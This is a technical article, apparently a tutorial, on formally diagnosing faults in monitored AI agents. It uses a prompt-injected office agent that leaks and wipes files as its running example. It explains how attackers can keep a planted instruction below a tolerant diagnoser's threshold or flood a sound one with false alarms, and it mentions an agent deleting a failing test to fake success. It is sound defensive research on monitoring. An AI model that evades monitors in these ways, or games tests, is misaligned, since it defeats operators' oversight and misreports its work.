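An uncertain verdict here means that the records fit both a healthy run and a faulty one. Bozzano and colleagues contrast this with the inconclusive verdicts of ordinary runtime verification, which checks a running program against a written property. For example, the property might be that an agent eventually answers every question. While a question is still open, no amount of information about the agent's present state can settle whether the property holds, because that depends on the future. The uncertainty in {S, L}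 is about something that has already happened, so anyone who knows whether the user approved the send could resolve it at once.

The state T from the last example would hide all unmodelled behaviour, because T allows every event and so the belief set can never become empty. After a fetch and an immediate deletion, the set would be {T}, and a correctly programmed tolerant diagnoser would report that a fault had certainly occurred. A designer who adds such a catch-all faulty state in effect treats everything outside the rest of the model as an attack.

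The model can also be wrong when the belief set isn't empty. Suppose the agent deletes its temporary copy of a file after an approved send, and the designer forgot to include this deletion in the model. The records are fetch, send, wipe, and the belief set is {L}. Because this unmodelled run produces the same records as a modelled attack, the tolerant diagnoser raises a false alarm and gives no warning that the model is wrong.

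### The words "sound" and "tolerant"

Researchers use the word "sound" in two almost opposite ways. In program analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, a method is usually called sound if it misses no violation, though it may warn about errors that can never occur. In runtime verification, alarms are often called sound if every one indicates a real violation, though the monitor may miss some violations. The sound diagnoser is sound in the program analysis sense, whereas the tolerant diagnoser would be the sound one in the runtime verification sense.

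Köhl's definition explains how both usages arose from the same idea. He calls a verdict sound if it claims no more than the records justify. If a verdict lists faults as certain, soundness means that every listed fault has occurred, which rules out false alarms. If it lists possible situations, soundness means that the true one is on the list, which rules out missed faults. Köhl also requires completeness, which means that a verdict must be as specific as the records allow. A program that always answers "anything is possible" is sound but not complete.

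The word "tolerant" is ambiguous too. Here, a tolerant diagnoser treats the agent as healthy for as long as a healthy explanation exists. Engineers also call a system fault-tolerant if it keeps working when some of its parts fail. Walter, Lincoln and Suri use the word in this second sense in *Formally Verified On-Line Diagnosis*, for diagnostic algorithms that withstand faults in the diagnostic process itself. A tolerant diagnoser does not have this ability.

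"Tolerant" and "sound" don't appear to be an established pair of terms in the diagnosis literature. Bozzano and colleagues call the absence of false alarms correctness. Walter and colleagues use "optimistic" and "pessimistic" diagnoses, which is closer to the contrast between the two rules. When comparing products or papers, checking which kind of error a method excludes is safer than relying on its label.

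### Specifying an alarm

A designer may also want to state how late an alarm can be, or to accept that some faults will never become certain. Bozzano and colleagues created a specification language for this purpose. Each specification names an alarm A, a condition β that the alarm should report, and one of three kinds of delay:

| Pattern | When A must go on | When A may be on |
|---|---|---|
| ExactDel(A, β, d) | exactly d steps after β holds | only if β held exactly d steps earlier |
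| BoundDel(A, β, d) | at some point within d steps after β holds | only if β held at some point within the last d steps |
| FiniteDel(A, β) | at some point after β holds, with no limit | only if β held at some earlier point |

A step is any event in the system, observable or hidden. In the last two patterns, "after" and "earlier" include the present moment. The middle column gives the completeness requirement, which prevents missed faults, and the right-hand column gives the correctness requirement, which prevents false alarms.

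For the office agent, let β be "the agent is in a faulty state". The fault takes the agent to D, the next step is the send, and the step after that is the first wipe. A tolerant diagnoser therefore satisfies BoundDel with d = 2. No diagnoser can satisfy it with d = 1, because completeness would require an alarm by the send, and that alarm would violate correctness, since the approved run has produced the same records up to that point.

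The right bound depends on what the alarm is for. The running example of Bozzano and colleagues is a device with two sensors, each with its own battery as a backup for the external power supply. If the power supply to one sensor fails, its battery takes over. The battery has a capacity of ten units, so the designers assume that the diagnoser has at most ten time units to report the failure. After the report, the system can switch both sensors to the other battery. A bound for an agent could similarly depend on, for example, how long a company can still cancel a payment.

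The requirements for FiniteDel can be written as formulas, together with a third requirement called maximality:

Correctness: G(A → Oβ)

Completeness: G(β → FA)

Maximality: G(KOβ → A)

G means "at every moment", O means "now or at some earlier moment", and F means "now or at some later moment". K means that a statement is true in every run that produces the same records. The diagnoser can change its alarm only when a record arrives, so the language evaluates A and K at those moments. Maximality requires the alarm to be on whenever the records prove that β has occurred.

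Correctness and maximality together determine when the alarm A is on. If A is on in one run, it is on in every run with the same records, because the diagnoser sees only the records. By correctness, β must have occurred in all of those runs, so KOβ is true. By maximality, A is also on whenever KOβ is true. Since the belief set contains the final states of all runs that fit the records, this is the tolerant rule, which turns the alarm on exactly when every state in the set is faulty.

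Every pattern in the language includes correctness, so none of them describes a sound alarm directly. A designer can still get one by specifying a maximal alarm with no delay for the condition "no fault has occurred so far" and inverting it. The maximal alarm is on exactly when every state in the belief set is healthy, so the sound alarm is on whenever at least one state is not.

Completeness is often too strong a requirement, because many faults become certain in some runs but not in others. A designer can instead require an alarm only in runs where the records eventually prove the fault. In the battery example, a leak in the first battery usually goes undetected. But if that battery was charged and the system has switched both sensors to the second one, the first should stop losing charge. If its level continues to fall, it must be leaking. The diagnoser can infer this only if it uses the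 earlier reading.

The wording of the condition matters more for tolerant alarms than for sound ones. In the same example, the diagnoser sees the difference between the two sensors' readings but not the readings themselves, so if one sensor fails, the records never show which. Suppose an office agent has followed an instruction from either an e-mail or a web page, and its records look the same either way. Separate tolerant alarms for the two sources would both stay silent, because the other source could also explain the records. A single tolerant alarm for "an instruction from either source" would go off. Under the sound rule, combining the alarms makes no difference, because an instruction from either source is possible exactly when at least one of the separate alarms is on.

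Thales Alenia Space tested the method on a model of the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a Mars probe, in a project funded by the European Space Agency. The model had 11 components, 10 faults and 90 bits of variables. The software generated a diagnoser with 754 states from it, and the team verified the diagnoser with a model checker, a program that examines all runs of a finite model. Most of the faults were not detectable in every run, so Bozzano and colleagues consider the weaker form of completeness crucial to the result. A second project added timing and covered three faults in each of two redundant units that measure the probe's motion. Its diagnoser had 2,413 states. Both projects received positive evaluations, but engineers who knew the spacecraft's design in detail had built the models, and no comparable design exists for an LLM.

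A company that already has a diagnoser can also use the specification to check it. Ordinary model checkers can handle the formulas without K, but maximality requires tools for reasoning about knowledge. Bombardelli, Bozzelli and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Asynchronous Logics for Hyperproperties*, have since identified a broader logic that covers such requirements for a single observer. A computer can still always decide whether a finite model satisfies formulas in this logic.

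### Choosing a rule by what the alarm does

If an alarm stops an agent automatically, the tolerant rule is usually the better choice. A sound diagnoser would stop the office agent at every fetch, so the agent could never finish a task that involved outside text. As long as the model is right, a tolerant diagnoser stops only agents that have followed a planted instruction. Stopping the agent at its first wipe saves the files it hasn't deleted yet, but cannot bring back the file it has already sent. The tolerant rule therefore works best for faults whose damage builds up gradually, such as a series of deletions or small payments.

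The argument changes if an interruption is only a minor inconvenience. The harness could hold a send for a minute and ask the user to confirm it, instead of killing the agent. A false alarm would then take the user one click to dismiss, while the company might lose its customer data if a fault were missed. Here it makes sense to interrupt the agent whenever a fault is possible. The harness would have to apply the sound rule just before the send, since the log entry comes too late.

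Walter and colleagues describe the same trade-off for groups of computers that check each other. An overly optimistic diagnosis leaves a faulty computer in service, which can lead to catastrophic failure, while an overly pessimistic one wastes healthy computers by taking them out of service. Bozzano and colleagues report the second problem in spacecraft, where very conservative designs lead to poor performance and to systems that people don't trust during critical phases. Operators who receive 200 false alarms a day from an office agent may well lose trust in the same way.

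The sound rule works well for a review queue because reviewers can use information that the log doesn't contain, and they can see from the belief set what to look for. With {S, L}, they only need to ask the user whether they approved the send. The queue can also discard any alarm that the diagnoser withdraws because all remaining states are healthy. Faults are permanent in the model, so such a withdrawal proves that none has occurred. In the office example, the alarms from ordinary tasks would disappear with the agent's reply, often before anyone had looked at them. But if an alarm ends because the belief set has become empty, the run must stay in the queue.

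A sound diagnoser is also useful when it raises no alarm, because the run then contains no fault. In an audit as large as Anthropic's review of its evaluation runs, auditors could use a sound diagnoser to rule out every run in which no faulty state was ever possible, then concentrate on the rest. They couldn't do this with a tolerant diagnoser, because it may raise no alarm on a run that contains a fault.

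A company can use both rules with one diagnoser, because they work from the same belief set. A set with both faulty and fault-free states would put the run in the review queue, and a set with only faulty states would stop the agent. If the set were empty, the run would go to someone who can inspect it and correct the model. An agent with access to sensitive data should probably wait until that person has looked at the run.

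Attackers can exploit either rule. If they know that the diagnoser is tolerant, they only have to leave one innocent explanation possible. If a planted instruction makes the agent send a file and then do nothing else, the belief set stays at {S, L} and the tolerant diagnoser never raises an alarm, however unlikely the approval was. Against a sound diagnoser, attackers can plant harmless text in many places to flood the reviewers with alarms. Both rules ignore how likely each state is, and a threshold based on probabilities can be a compromise if the operator has reliable figures.

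## Faults that cannot be told from normal behaviour

A designer can find out before deployment whether a model allows faults that a tolerant diagnoser would never report, such as a leak after which the agent stops. To do this, the designer checks the model for diagnosability, a property that Sampath and colleagues introduced in 1995.

### Certainty within a fixed delay

A fault is diagnosable with delay d if the records always prove it at most d steps after it occurs. The records prove a fault when every run of the model that produces them contains it. Hidden events count as steps too, and the same d must work for all runs. Bollig expresses this as a formula, which in the notation used above for alarms is:

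G(β → XᵈKOβ)

Here β means that the fault occurs now, and Xᵈ means "d steps later". Whenever the fault occurs, the records d steps later must fit only runs in which it has occurred.

The office agent's fault is diagnosable with delay 2, the same bound that its tolerant alarm satisfied, because the fault becomes certain only at the wipe, which follows the send. This assumes that every run keeps producing events. If the agent stops after the send, the wipe never happens and the fault never becomes certain.

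The delay also limits how long a suspicion can last in a healthy run. Bollig proves that a fault is diagnosable with delay d exactly when the observer of a healthy run can always rule out faults that are d or more steps old. With the office agent, a sound diagnoser may raise a false alarm after a fetch and keep the alarm on after a send, but that suspicion ends at the next step. A new fetch can then raise another suspicion. The equivalence holds for a single diagnoser but fails when several diagnosers each see only part of the records.

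The observer becomes certain of the leak only at the wipe, which is too late to stop it. *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also studies a stronger property, prognosability, which requires that an observer can predict every fault before it occurs. The office agent's fault is not prognosable, because after any fetch the agent may still reply to its user and work normally forever.

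### What an observer can know

The operator K comes from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. An observer knows a statement only if it is true in every run that fits the records, no matter how confident the observer is. If the records fit a million faulty runs and one healthy run, the observer does not know that a fault has occurred.

Bollig defines a diagnoser with delay d as a function that maps each sequence of records to either an alarm or silence. The alarm must be on from d steps after any fault onward, and it must stay off in every healthy run. He proves that such a function exists exactly when the fault is diagnosable with delay d.

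A diagnoser without false alarms cannot raise an alarm until the observer knows of the fault. An earlier alarm would be false in a healthy run with the same records, which is also why the diagnoser has to stay silent on a mixed belief set. For the other half of the proof, Bollig uses the tolerant diagnoser, a program that raises an alarm exactly when the observer knows of the fault. If the fault is diagnosable with delay d, this program raises the alarm at most d steps after the fault.

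The proof applies to every kind of diagnoser. An LLM that reads the log may judge well which explanation is more likely, but when the belief set is mixed, it cannot establish whether a fault occurred. If a fault is not diagnosable, every monitor with the same records will either give some false alarms or miss some faults.

### The two-copy test

A designer can test diagnosability with a finite search even when the model has infinitely many runs. It is enough to examine runs in pairs, because a delay of d steps is too short if two runs produce the same records but one had a fault d steps ago and the other is healthy.

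The search runs two copies of the model side by side, a construction called the twin plant. Both copies start in an initial state, but only the first can take the fault. A hidden event moves only one copy. An observable event moves both at once and can happen only if both allow it, so the two runs always have the same record.

A pair of states is ambiguous if the first copy is faulty, since the second is always healthy. The designer looks for a cycle of ambiguous pairs in which the faulty copy takes at least one step. If there is one, the two runs can repeat it forever and the fault is not diagnosable. If there is none, the faulty copy can take only a limited number of steps before the ambiguity ends, because a longer ambiguous run would return to an earlier pair and form such a cycle.

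For the office agent, the first copy can be in any of six states and the second in any of the four healthy ones, which gives 24 pairs. The search reaches nine of them, and three are ambiguous:

| Faulty copy | Healthy copy | Latest record | Possible next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | E | fetch | the healthy copy moves to A |
| D | A | fetch | both copies send |
| L | S | send | none, because L allows only a wipe and S only a receipt |

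There is no cycle. After the fault, the faulty copy's first step is the send, and its second step ends the ambiguity. The search therefore also gives the delay of 2.

A model with n states has at most n² pairs, so the twin plant is only quadratic in the size of the model, according to *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*. A computer can search a graph for cycles in time proportional to the graph's size, so the test takes polynomial time. The earlier 22-state model with the delayed deletion has more than a million belief sets but at most 484 pairs. Pairs are enough because a single healthy explanation of the records prevents certainty, so the test doesn't have to track every possible explanation, as a belief set does.

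Comparing two runs at a time is not enough to check a related property, opacity. A fault is opaque if the observer never learns of it in any run, which is what an attacker would want. Showing that a fault is not opaque requires finding records that no healthy run could produce, and that means checking all healthy runs with those records. According to the same tutorial, deciding opacity is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known.

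Even n² pairs of states can be too many when the model combines several agents. Ten office agents have about 60 million combined states, which form up to 3.7 quadrillion pairs. For this reason, Hu and colleagues consider the test impractical for systems with many components.

The standard test also assumes that every state allows some event and that no run contains an endless series of hidden events. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) shows that the twin plant and a similar construction, the verifier, usually fail when either assumption is false. A faulty run that ends may leave its fault uncertain without forming a cycle, and endless hidden events can create a misleading cycle in which only the healthy copy moves. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) describes a variant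 that needs neither assumption and still runs in polynomial time.

### A fault that never becomes certain

Real agents sometimes go idle. To include an idle agent in the model, the designer can have the harness ping it every minute and log the reply. This adds one observable event, ping, to both S and L, and doesn't change the agent's state.

The fault is no longer diagnosable, because after the leak the agent can answer pings forever without deleting anything. The records are fetch, send, ping, ping and so on, the same as after an approved send if no receipt arrived. For any delay d the designer proposes, one send and d − 1 pings make up d steps, and the records still fit the approved run. In the two-copy test, a ping takes the pair (L, S) back to itself, which is a cycle.

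The belief set therefore stays at {S, L} for as long as only pings arrive. The tolerant diagnoser raises no alarm after the leak, and the sound one keeps its alarm on even if the user approved the send. A wipe would still prove the fault, so the fault is not opaque, but a wipe may never occur. The earlier model had a delay of 2 only because it assumed that the agent would always go on to delete files.

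The designer might know that the planted instruction always leads to a deletion sooner or later. In Bollig's example of this kind, a system emits p for an arbitrary finite time after an error and then emits r forever. An observer eventually becomes certain of every error, but no fixed delay works for all runs. Likewise, no number of pings would let an operator of the office agent rule out a leak. Bollig notes that this can happen only if the model has an extra condition that excludes endless waiting. In an ordinary finite model, if an observer eventually becomes certain of every fault, some fixed delay works for all runs.

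### Identical tool calls with different causes

Tool calls often don't show why an agent acted. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test in two runs, once because the user asked it to remove outdated tests and once to make its code appear correct. If the calls, arguments and results are identical, any diagnoser that reads only these must give the same answer for both runs.

*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this as a general lemma. Let ϱ(X) be everything a monitor can read about a state X, and let P be a property of states. If two states X⁺ and X⁻ look the same, so that ϱ(X⁺) = ϱ(X⁻), but only X⁺ has P, then no monitor whose decision depends only on ϱ(X) can be both sound and complete for P.

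The lemma uses "sound" in the runtime verification sense, so a sound monitor reports P only where P holds, as a tolerant diagnoser reports a fault only where there is one. A complete monitor reports P wherever it holds. The proof reuses the argument about mixed belief sets, since any single answer is wrong for one of the two states. Randomizing the answer doesn't help, because the monitor would have to report P with probability 1 for X⁺ and probability 0 for X⁻ from the same observations.

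The lemma doesn't require a model of states and events, so it applies to any monitor of any agent. But it covers only what the monitor has read so far. Two runs that look alike now may differ at the next record, as the office agent's runs do after the send. Showing that a fault can stay uncertain forever requires a pair of runs whose records never differ, and the two-copy test looks for such a pair.

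Zhang and colleagues apply the lemma to groups of agents that divide up a task. A monitor that receives only the pattern of interactions, without names, times or contents, cannot always determine whether evidence supports the agents' claims about their work. Few real logs contain so little, and the experiments used richer records. They show more clearly how the lack of a particular kind of information causes a monitor to miss particular faults. One monitor read what the agents did, and another read the list of open tasks and who was responsible for them. Each was scored by F1, which combines the share of its reports that were correct with the share of defects it found and has a maximum of 1.

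| What the monitor read | Unsupported work, scripted agents | Unsupported work, LLM agents | Poor assignment of tasks, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and messages | 0.810 | 0.952 | 0 |
| Tasks and assignments | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, with the links between them | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The perfect scores in the last row are almost guaranteed, because the researchers define both defects in terms of the full record. The zeros are more informative, since each marks a defect that depends on information the monitor did not have. The LLM also had only half a billion parameters, and it only chose actions from a prepared list.

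### How far the non-identifiability theorem reaches

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, claims more broadly that enforcement systems are structurally unable to determine whether an agent still behaves as its operator originally authorised. He calls the set of authorised runs A₀. The enforcement system produces a signal g, which is 1 if a run contains a rule violation and 0 otherwise. His local observability assumption is that the system computes g by checking individual actions against fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden tools, without considering the run as a whole.

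The theorem states that under this assumption, if A₀ is neither empty nor the set of all runs, then A₀ ∉ σ(g). Here σ(g) is the collection of sets of runs that the signal g can identify. Since g has two values, these are the empty set, the set of all runs, the runs with g = 0 and the runs with g = 1. If the theorem holds, no function of g can determine whether a run belongs to such an A₀.

But the stated conditions are not sufficient. Suppose an agent has two tools, read and delete, and its operator authorises exactly the runs without a deletion. The enforcement system forbids deletion. The stated conditions hold, since the system checks each action separately and A₀ is neither empty nor the set of all runs, yet g = 0 identifies A₀ perfectly. The proof excludes such cases by taking for granted that an unauthorised run breaks a condition on the whole run, such as a required share of safe actions.

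Fernandez does describe A₀ as a property of whole runs when he introduces it. With this as an additional premise, the theorem is correct but adds little to its premises. If single actions cannot determine whether a run is authorised, a signal based only on single actions cannot determine it either. The last step applies the lemma of Zhang and colleagues to one authorised and one unauthorised run that both have g = 0.

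The theorem therefore depends on the local observability assumption. Without it, g could count the safe actions in a run and return 1 when their share falls too low. This signal would still be one bit, but it could match A₀ exactly. Fernandez concedes that a signal with access to the authorised behaviour could fall outside the theorem, but says that every practical enforcement mechanism he knows of satisfies the assumption. This is doubtful as a general claim, because a policy engine can keep a count or record that an agent has read outside text. A diagnoser with a belief set also keeps information about earlier events, so the theorem does not apply to it.

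His experiments have the same limitation. In a simulation of 300 steps, the agent's share of safe tool calls fell from 72% in the first 50 steps to 26% in the last 50, and the enforcement signal stayed at 0. However, the signal could not have changed, because the forbidden tools were not among the six available to the agent and it never came near the limit on delegation. Fernandez's own monitor did detect the drift by comparing the recent mix of tools with a frozen sample from the start, although it took about 200 steps to reach its alarm threshold. This result is a good reason to keep the full sequence of calls instead of only a rule checker's verdicts.

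### Adding a record or refining an event

If the two-copy test finds an endless ambiguous pair, the pair also shows the designer what to record. In the model with pings, the pair (L, S) arises because the diagnoser cannot observe whether the user approved the send. The company could require users to give approval through a channel that the harness logs. A fetch would then lead to the belief set {E, D}, an approval to {A} and a send after the approval to {S}. A send without an approval would lead to {L}. The fault would be diagnosable with delay 1, regardless of the number of pings. The harness could even block an unapproved send, since its log would contain no approval.

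The designer can also split an existing event into finer ones. The model treats all sends alike, but the log could record whether each send goes to a known contact or a new address. If users approve only sends to known contacts and planted instructions always name a new address, this distinction is enough to tell the two cases apart. If users sometimes approve new addresses, sends to those addresses remain ambiguous. Hu and colleagues cite work that automates this relabelling with integer linear programming, a method for finding the best choice under constraints.

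More detailed records take more storage and computing power, so a designer may want to record only what the diagnosis needs. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) considers observers that change what they record based on what they have already observed. To test one, the designer combines it with the system model and checks the result for diagnosability. This takes polynomial time and also gives the smallest possible delay in detecting the fault. It is best to start by testing an observer that records every observable event all the time, because if the fault is not diagnosable even then, no selection from the same events can help. The office agent with pings and unlogged approvals is such a case, since its fault is not diagnosable even though its diagnoser reads every observable event.

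Without the pings, a tolerant diagnoser for the office agent could read only the wipes and still detect the fault with delay 2, because no healthy run contains a wipe. A sound diagnoser reading only the wipes would keep its alarm on from the start, because it could never rule out a leak. Neither diagnoser could recognise a wipe directly after a fetch as unmodelled behaviour. Diagnosability is therefore only a minimum requirement for a log. It also assumes that the log is complete, and one lost line can leave even a diagnosable fault uncertain.

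### Active diagnosis

An operator can act to produce a useful record instead of waiting for one. *A pragmatic approach to active failure diagnosis of discrete-event systems* (Okker, 2021) develops such a method for industrial machines. When a monitor detects a failure, the diagnoser stops normal operation. It then repeatedly activates parts of the machine and reads the sensors, ruling out possible causes until ideally only one remains. Okker tested the method on a prototype with deliberately introduced faults.

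For the office agent, the simplest query is to ask the user "Did you approve this send?" while the agent is paused. The diagnoser needs to ask only when the belief set is {S, L}. "Yes" reduces it to {S} and "no" to {L}, however many pings have arrived. In the model, the query adds two observable events, one possible only in S and the other only in L. The fault is diagnosable again if the user always answers correctly.

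A useful query must have different answers in the healthy and faulty cases, and it must do no harm. The harness should not ask the agent whether it had approval, since a "yes" would fit both S and L. It should instead ask the user, through a channel the agent does not control. A user who has forgotten the phone call can still give the wrong answer, and one who is asked many such questions may start to answer "yes" without checking.

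Researchers also use the term "active diagnosis" for preventing ambiguity in advance. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) contrasts the two approaches. In the first, the operator interrupts the system's work to run actions that separate the possible explanations. In the second, a controller forbids actions that could lead to states where diagnosis is impossible, so the system can keep working. For example, the harness could stop the agent from fetching outside text while it has access to confidential files. The agent could then do less, but a planted instruction could no longer make it leak those files.

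Finding suitable restrictions automatically is much harder than testing a model. Hu and colleagues note that active diagnosis in this second sense is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model. For a model as small as the office agent's, a designer can try a restriction and repeat the two-copy test. However, the test counts steps rather than time, so a restriction that passes may still leave the operator waiting. For example, if the harness stopped sending pings after a send, this would restore the original model and its delay of 2, but an idle agent would still produce neither a receipt nor a wipe.

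## Lost, late and unreliable records

Both alarm rules need a log that contains every observable event in the right order. Real logs are often incomplete or out of order, because a collector can restart or a connection can fail while the agent keeps working. A single missing line can give the diagnoser the wrong belief set.

### One missing record

Suppose the office agent leaks a file and begins to delete others, but the record of the send is missing from the log. The diagnoser receives a fetch followed by a wipe, which empties the belief set, so it reports unmodelled behaviour even though the agent is in state L and its behaviour fits the model.

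An empty belief set at least alerts the operator, but a lost record can also leave a set that looks normal and doesn't contain the true state. Suppose the agent finishes one task, fetches a second page and begins to follow an instruction planted in it, but the log is missing the second fetch. The diagnoser receives only one fetch and one reply, so its belief set is {C}. It therefore stays silent after a fault, which a sound diagnoser should never do. The set becomes empty only once the agent has sent the file.

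Lost or late records can also make the tolerant rule fail. In the improved model, users approve sends through a logged channel, so a send without an approval leads to {L}. If the log loses the approval, the tolerant diagnoser raises a false alarm and may stop an agent that did what its user asked. The same happens if the approval record arrives after the record of the send.

### Allowing for losses in the model

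A designer can add losses to the model by giving every observable event a hidden copy that has the same effect on the agent but leaves no record. If the model allows at most one loss per run, its states must also indicate whether that loss has happened, which doubles the office agent's states from six to twelve.

With this allowance, the belief set after a fetch contains all six of the agent's states, because the agent may since have replied or sent a file without leaving a record. A wipe is possible only in L, so observing one next reduces the set to {L}, and the tolerant diagnoser correctly raises an alarm.

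Allowing for one lost record makes the sound diagnoser's alarm less informative. Before any record arrives, the agent may already have fetched a page without the fetch being recorded and begun to follow an instruction in it. The first belief set is therefore {C, E, A, D} instead of {C}, and the sound diagnoser raises an alarm before it has observed anything. After a fetch and a reply the set is {C, E, A, D} again, so finishing an ordinary task no longer ends the alarm. The alarm becomes informative only when it can be inferred from the log that the one allowed loss has already happened. For example, two fetches in a row prove that a reply is missing, and after the next reply the belief set is {C}.

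Allowing for more losses never makes the belief set smaller, so it has the same effect as an approximation from above. The tolerant rule misses more faults, and the sound rule gives more false alarms. If the model leaves out a loss that can occur, the set may be too small, and then neither guarantee holds. The limit on losses should therefore be the lowest one that covers every loss that can occur.

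The limit on lost records also affects how long a tolerant diagnoser may need. With a complete log, the leak is certain after two steps. If the log can lose up to k records, it may take k + 2 steps, because the first k wipes may be missing. With no limit on losses, the delay has no bound, because the log could lose every wipe. The tolerant alarm still can't be false in this model, because any wipe that appears can only come from L.

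Allowing for a lost record can also hide a gap in the model. If the agent deletes a temporary file right after a fetch, and the designer forgot to model this, the original diagnoser reports unmodelled behaviour. The diagnoser that allows for a loss infers that a send is missing from the records and reports a fault as certain.

### Late and reordered records

For late records, the designer can add a queue to the model. Each event becomes a hidden event that adds a record to the queue, and the diagnoser observes the record only when it leaves. A queue that keeps records in order represents delay, and one that releases them in any order also represents reordering. The queue makes the model grow quickly. With five kinds of record and at most two in transit, the queue has 31 possible states, so the office agent's six states become up to 186.

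Waiting for late records is often simpler. If no record is more than ten seconds late, the diagnoser can hold records for ten seconds each and sort them by timestamp before it updates the belief set. It can then use the original model, but every alarm comes ten seconds later. The clocks also have to agree, because sorting can put an approval and a send in the wrong order if the time between them is less than the difference between two clocks.

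### What noise does to a verdict

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) treats all these problems in one logic. It starts from four small changes to a log: losing an entry, swapping two neighbouring entries, replacing an entry with a different one, and repeating an entry. A designer can combine, repeat or reverse these changes. Reversing a loss, for instance, gives an insertion.

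Ferguson and colleagues' monitor should act only if every run that could have produced the log it received is bad, which is the tolerant rule applied to noisy records. They prove that this is the most sensitive condition that never gives a false alarm, but concede that it mostly restates the problem, since existing monitoring tools can't check it directly.

For counts, they turn it into a condition that ordinary tools can check. Suppose three forbidden deletions count as a fault, and noise may have replaced up to two entries in the log. To avoid every false alarm, the monitor has to wait until the log contains 3 + 2 = 5 deletions, but to catch every fault, it has to raise an alarm at 3 − 2 = 1. If the log contains one to four deletions, nobody can tell whether three actually happened.

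The framework calls a verdict trustworthy under a given kind of noise if, whenever the received log supports it, the original log would have supported it too. If the log can only lose entries, the verdict "the agent has deleted a file" is trustworthy, because a recorded deletion still proves it. The inconclusive verdict is not trustworthy, because a log that shows no deletion may have lost the entry for one. The verdict that the office agent's wipe occurred is trustworthy for the same reason as the deletion verdict, which is why the tolerant diagnoser handles lost entries so well.

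A second log with a different weakness can also help. Suppose one log may have swapped two neighbouring entries, and another may have replaced one entry. If both show the same sequence and no event in it repeats, every entry except the last must be correct. A swap within the sequence would have made two entries wrong, and the second log can have only one wrong entry. The last entry remains doubtful because it may have been swapped with a later one. For an agent, the two logs could come from the harness and the network.

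### Numbered records

The drawback of allowing for losses is that the diagnoser has to consider a possible loss at every moment, even when none has happened. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) instead have each source number its records consecutively. If record 3 arrives and record 2 doesn't, record 2 must exist. This test never reports a false gap as long as the source numbers its records correctly.

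Suppose one counter numbers all the office agent's records. The diagnoser receives the fetch as number 1 and the wipe as number 3, so exactly one record is missing between them. It moves each state in {E, A, D} along whatever observable event that state allows, which gives {C, S, L}. The wipe then leaves {L}. The missing record may still arrive, so the diagnoser should keep the belief set from before the gap and recompute if it does.

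The table compares the three approaches.

| What the agent did | Records that arrived | No allowance | One loss allowed | Numbered records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | none | {C} | {C, E, A, D} | {C} |
| finished an ordinary task | fetch, reply | {C} | {C, E, A, D} | {C} |
| leaked a file and deleted another; send lost | fetch, wipe | empty | {L} | {L} |
| finished a task, then followed an instruction in a second page; second fetch lost | fetch, reply | {C}, wrong | {C, E, A, D} | {C}, correct only up to the reply |

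In the last row, the missing record is the newest one, so no later number reveals the gap. Kekatos and colleagues solve this by having each source send a short summary at regular intervals. The summary contains the source's highest record number so far and the time. Once the diagnoser has every record up to that number, it can confirm that its evidence from that source is complete up to that time. With several sources, the evidence as a whole is complete only up to the earliest of their times, which the paper calls the evidence frontier.

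A sound diagnoser can use the frontier to avoid a permanent alarm. Its silence then means only "no fault up to 10:42". The frontier also solves the problem of the late approval, because the diagnoser can wait until the approval channel's records are complete up to the time of the send. If they still show no approval, none was given before the send, and {L} is justified.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the summaries on the system that monitors a swarm of four surveillance robots, whose missions are planned by an LLM. They blocked one important record in one run and jammed a robot in another. They also compared what each robot could transmit per reporting period. In the table below, a false all-clear is a verdict of "no violation, evidence complete" when there was a violation.

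| What each robot sent | Bytes per period | False all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| all events and the summary | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| half of the events and the summary | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| only the summary | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| all events, no summary | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Leaving out the summary cut traffic by less than 7% and caused 25 false all-clears. Leaving out events was safer but made the monitor useless, because it returned "unknown" every time instead of detecting the violation. The test simulated transport and timing, and its byte counts are nominal, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures.

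The source should number its own records. In another test, the researchers destroyed a coordinator, a computer that collects records from several robots, together with the records it hadn't yet forwarded. When the coordinator had done the numbering, its replacement started a new sequence, so no gap appeared and the monitor gave false all-clears for 22 time steps, until the end of the mission. When the robots had done the numbering, the false all-clears lasted 7 steps, until the next report from an affected robot exposed the gap. Only verdicts limited to the evidence frontier avoided false all-clears, and they lagged about four steps behind events. The lost records could be recovered only if the robots had kept their copies until the final recipient confirmed receiving them. A company's log server can fail in the same way as the coordinator, so the harness should keep its records until the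 diagnoser has them.

If an agent follows CNCF's advice not to wait for its logging server, records pile up in its buffer during an outage. Kekatos and colleagues point out that silently deleting the oldest records when the buffer is full destroys the information about the gap, while visibly rejecting new records preserves it.

### Silent sources

Numbering can't show whether a source that sends nothing is idle or having its messages blocked. The usual remedy is a timeout, where the diagnoser marks the source as unavailable if its regular summary is overdue by more than a set time. The diagnoser has to run the timer itself, because an attacker who cuts off a source also cuts off any signal the source would send about itself.

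Unless there is a known limit on how late a message can be, a timeout can be wrong because an overdue summary may only be slow. A gap in the numbers doesn't have this problem. The two methods also detect different failures. When Kekatos and colleagues switched off the gap check, their monitor gave one false all-clear after a dropped record and none with a jammed robot. When they switched off only the clock, it gave none after the dropped record and two with the jammed robot.

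### Why "unknown" has to be a possible answer

No combination of these methods lets a monitor always give the right answer on time. Kekatos and colleagues prove this for faults that a finite set of events can establish and that no further event can disprove, when the necessary events come from at least two sources. An attacker may block or delay messages for as long as they like but can't forge them. The proof uses three properties:

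- A monitor is *sound* if it never gives a false all-clear and never reports a violation that hasn't happened.
- It is *decisive* if it never answers "unknown".
- It is *available* if it answers by every deadline.

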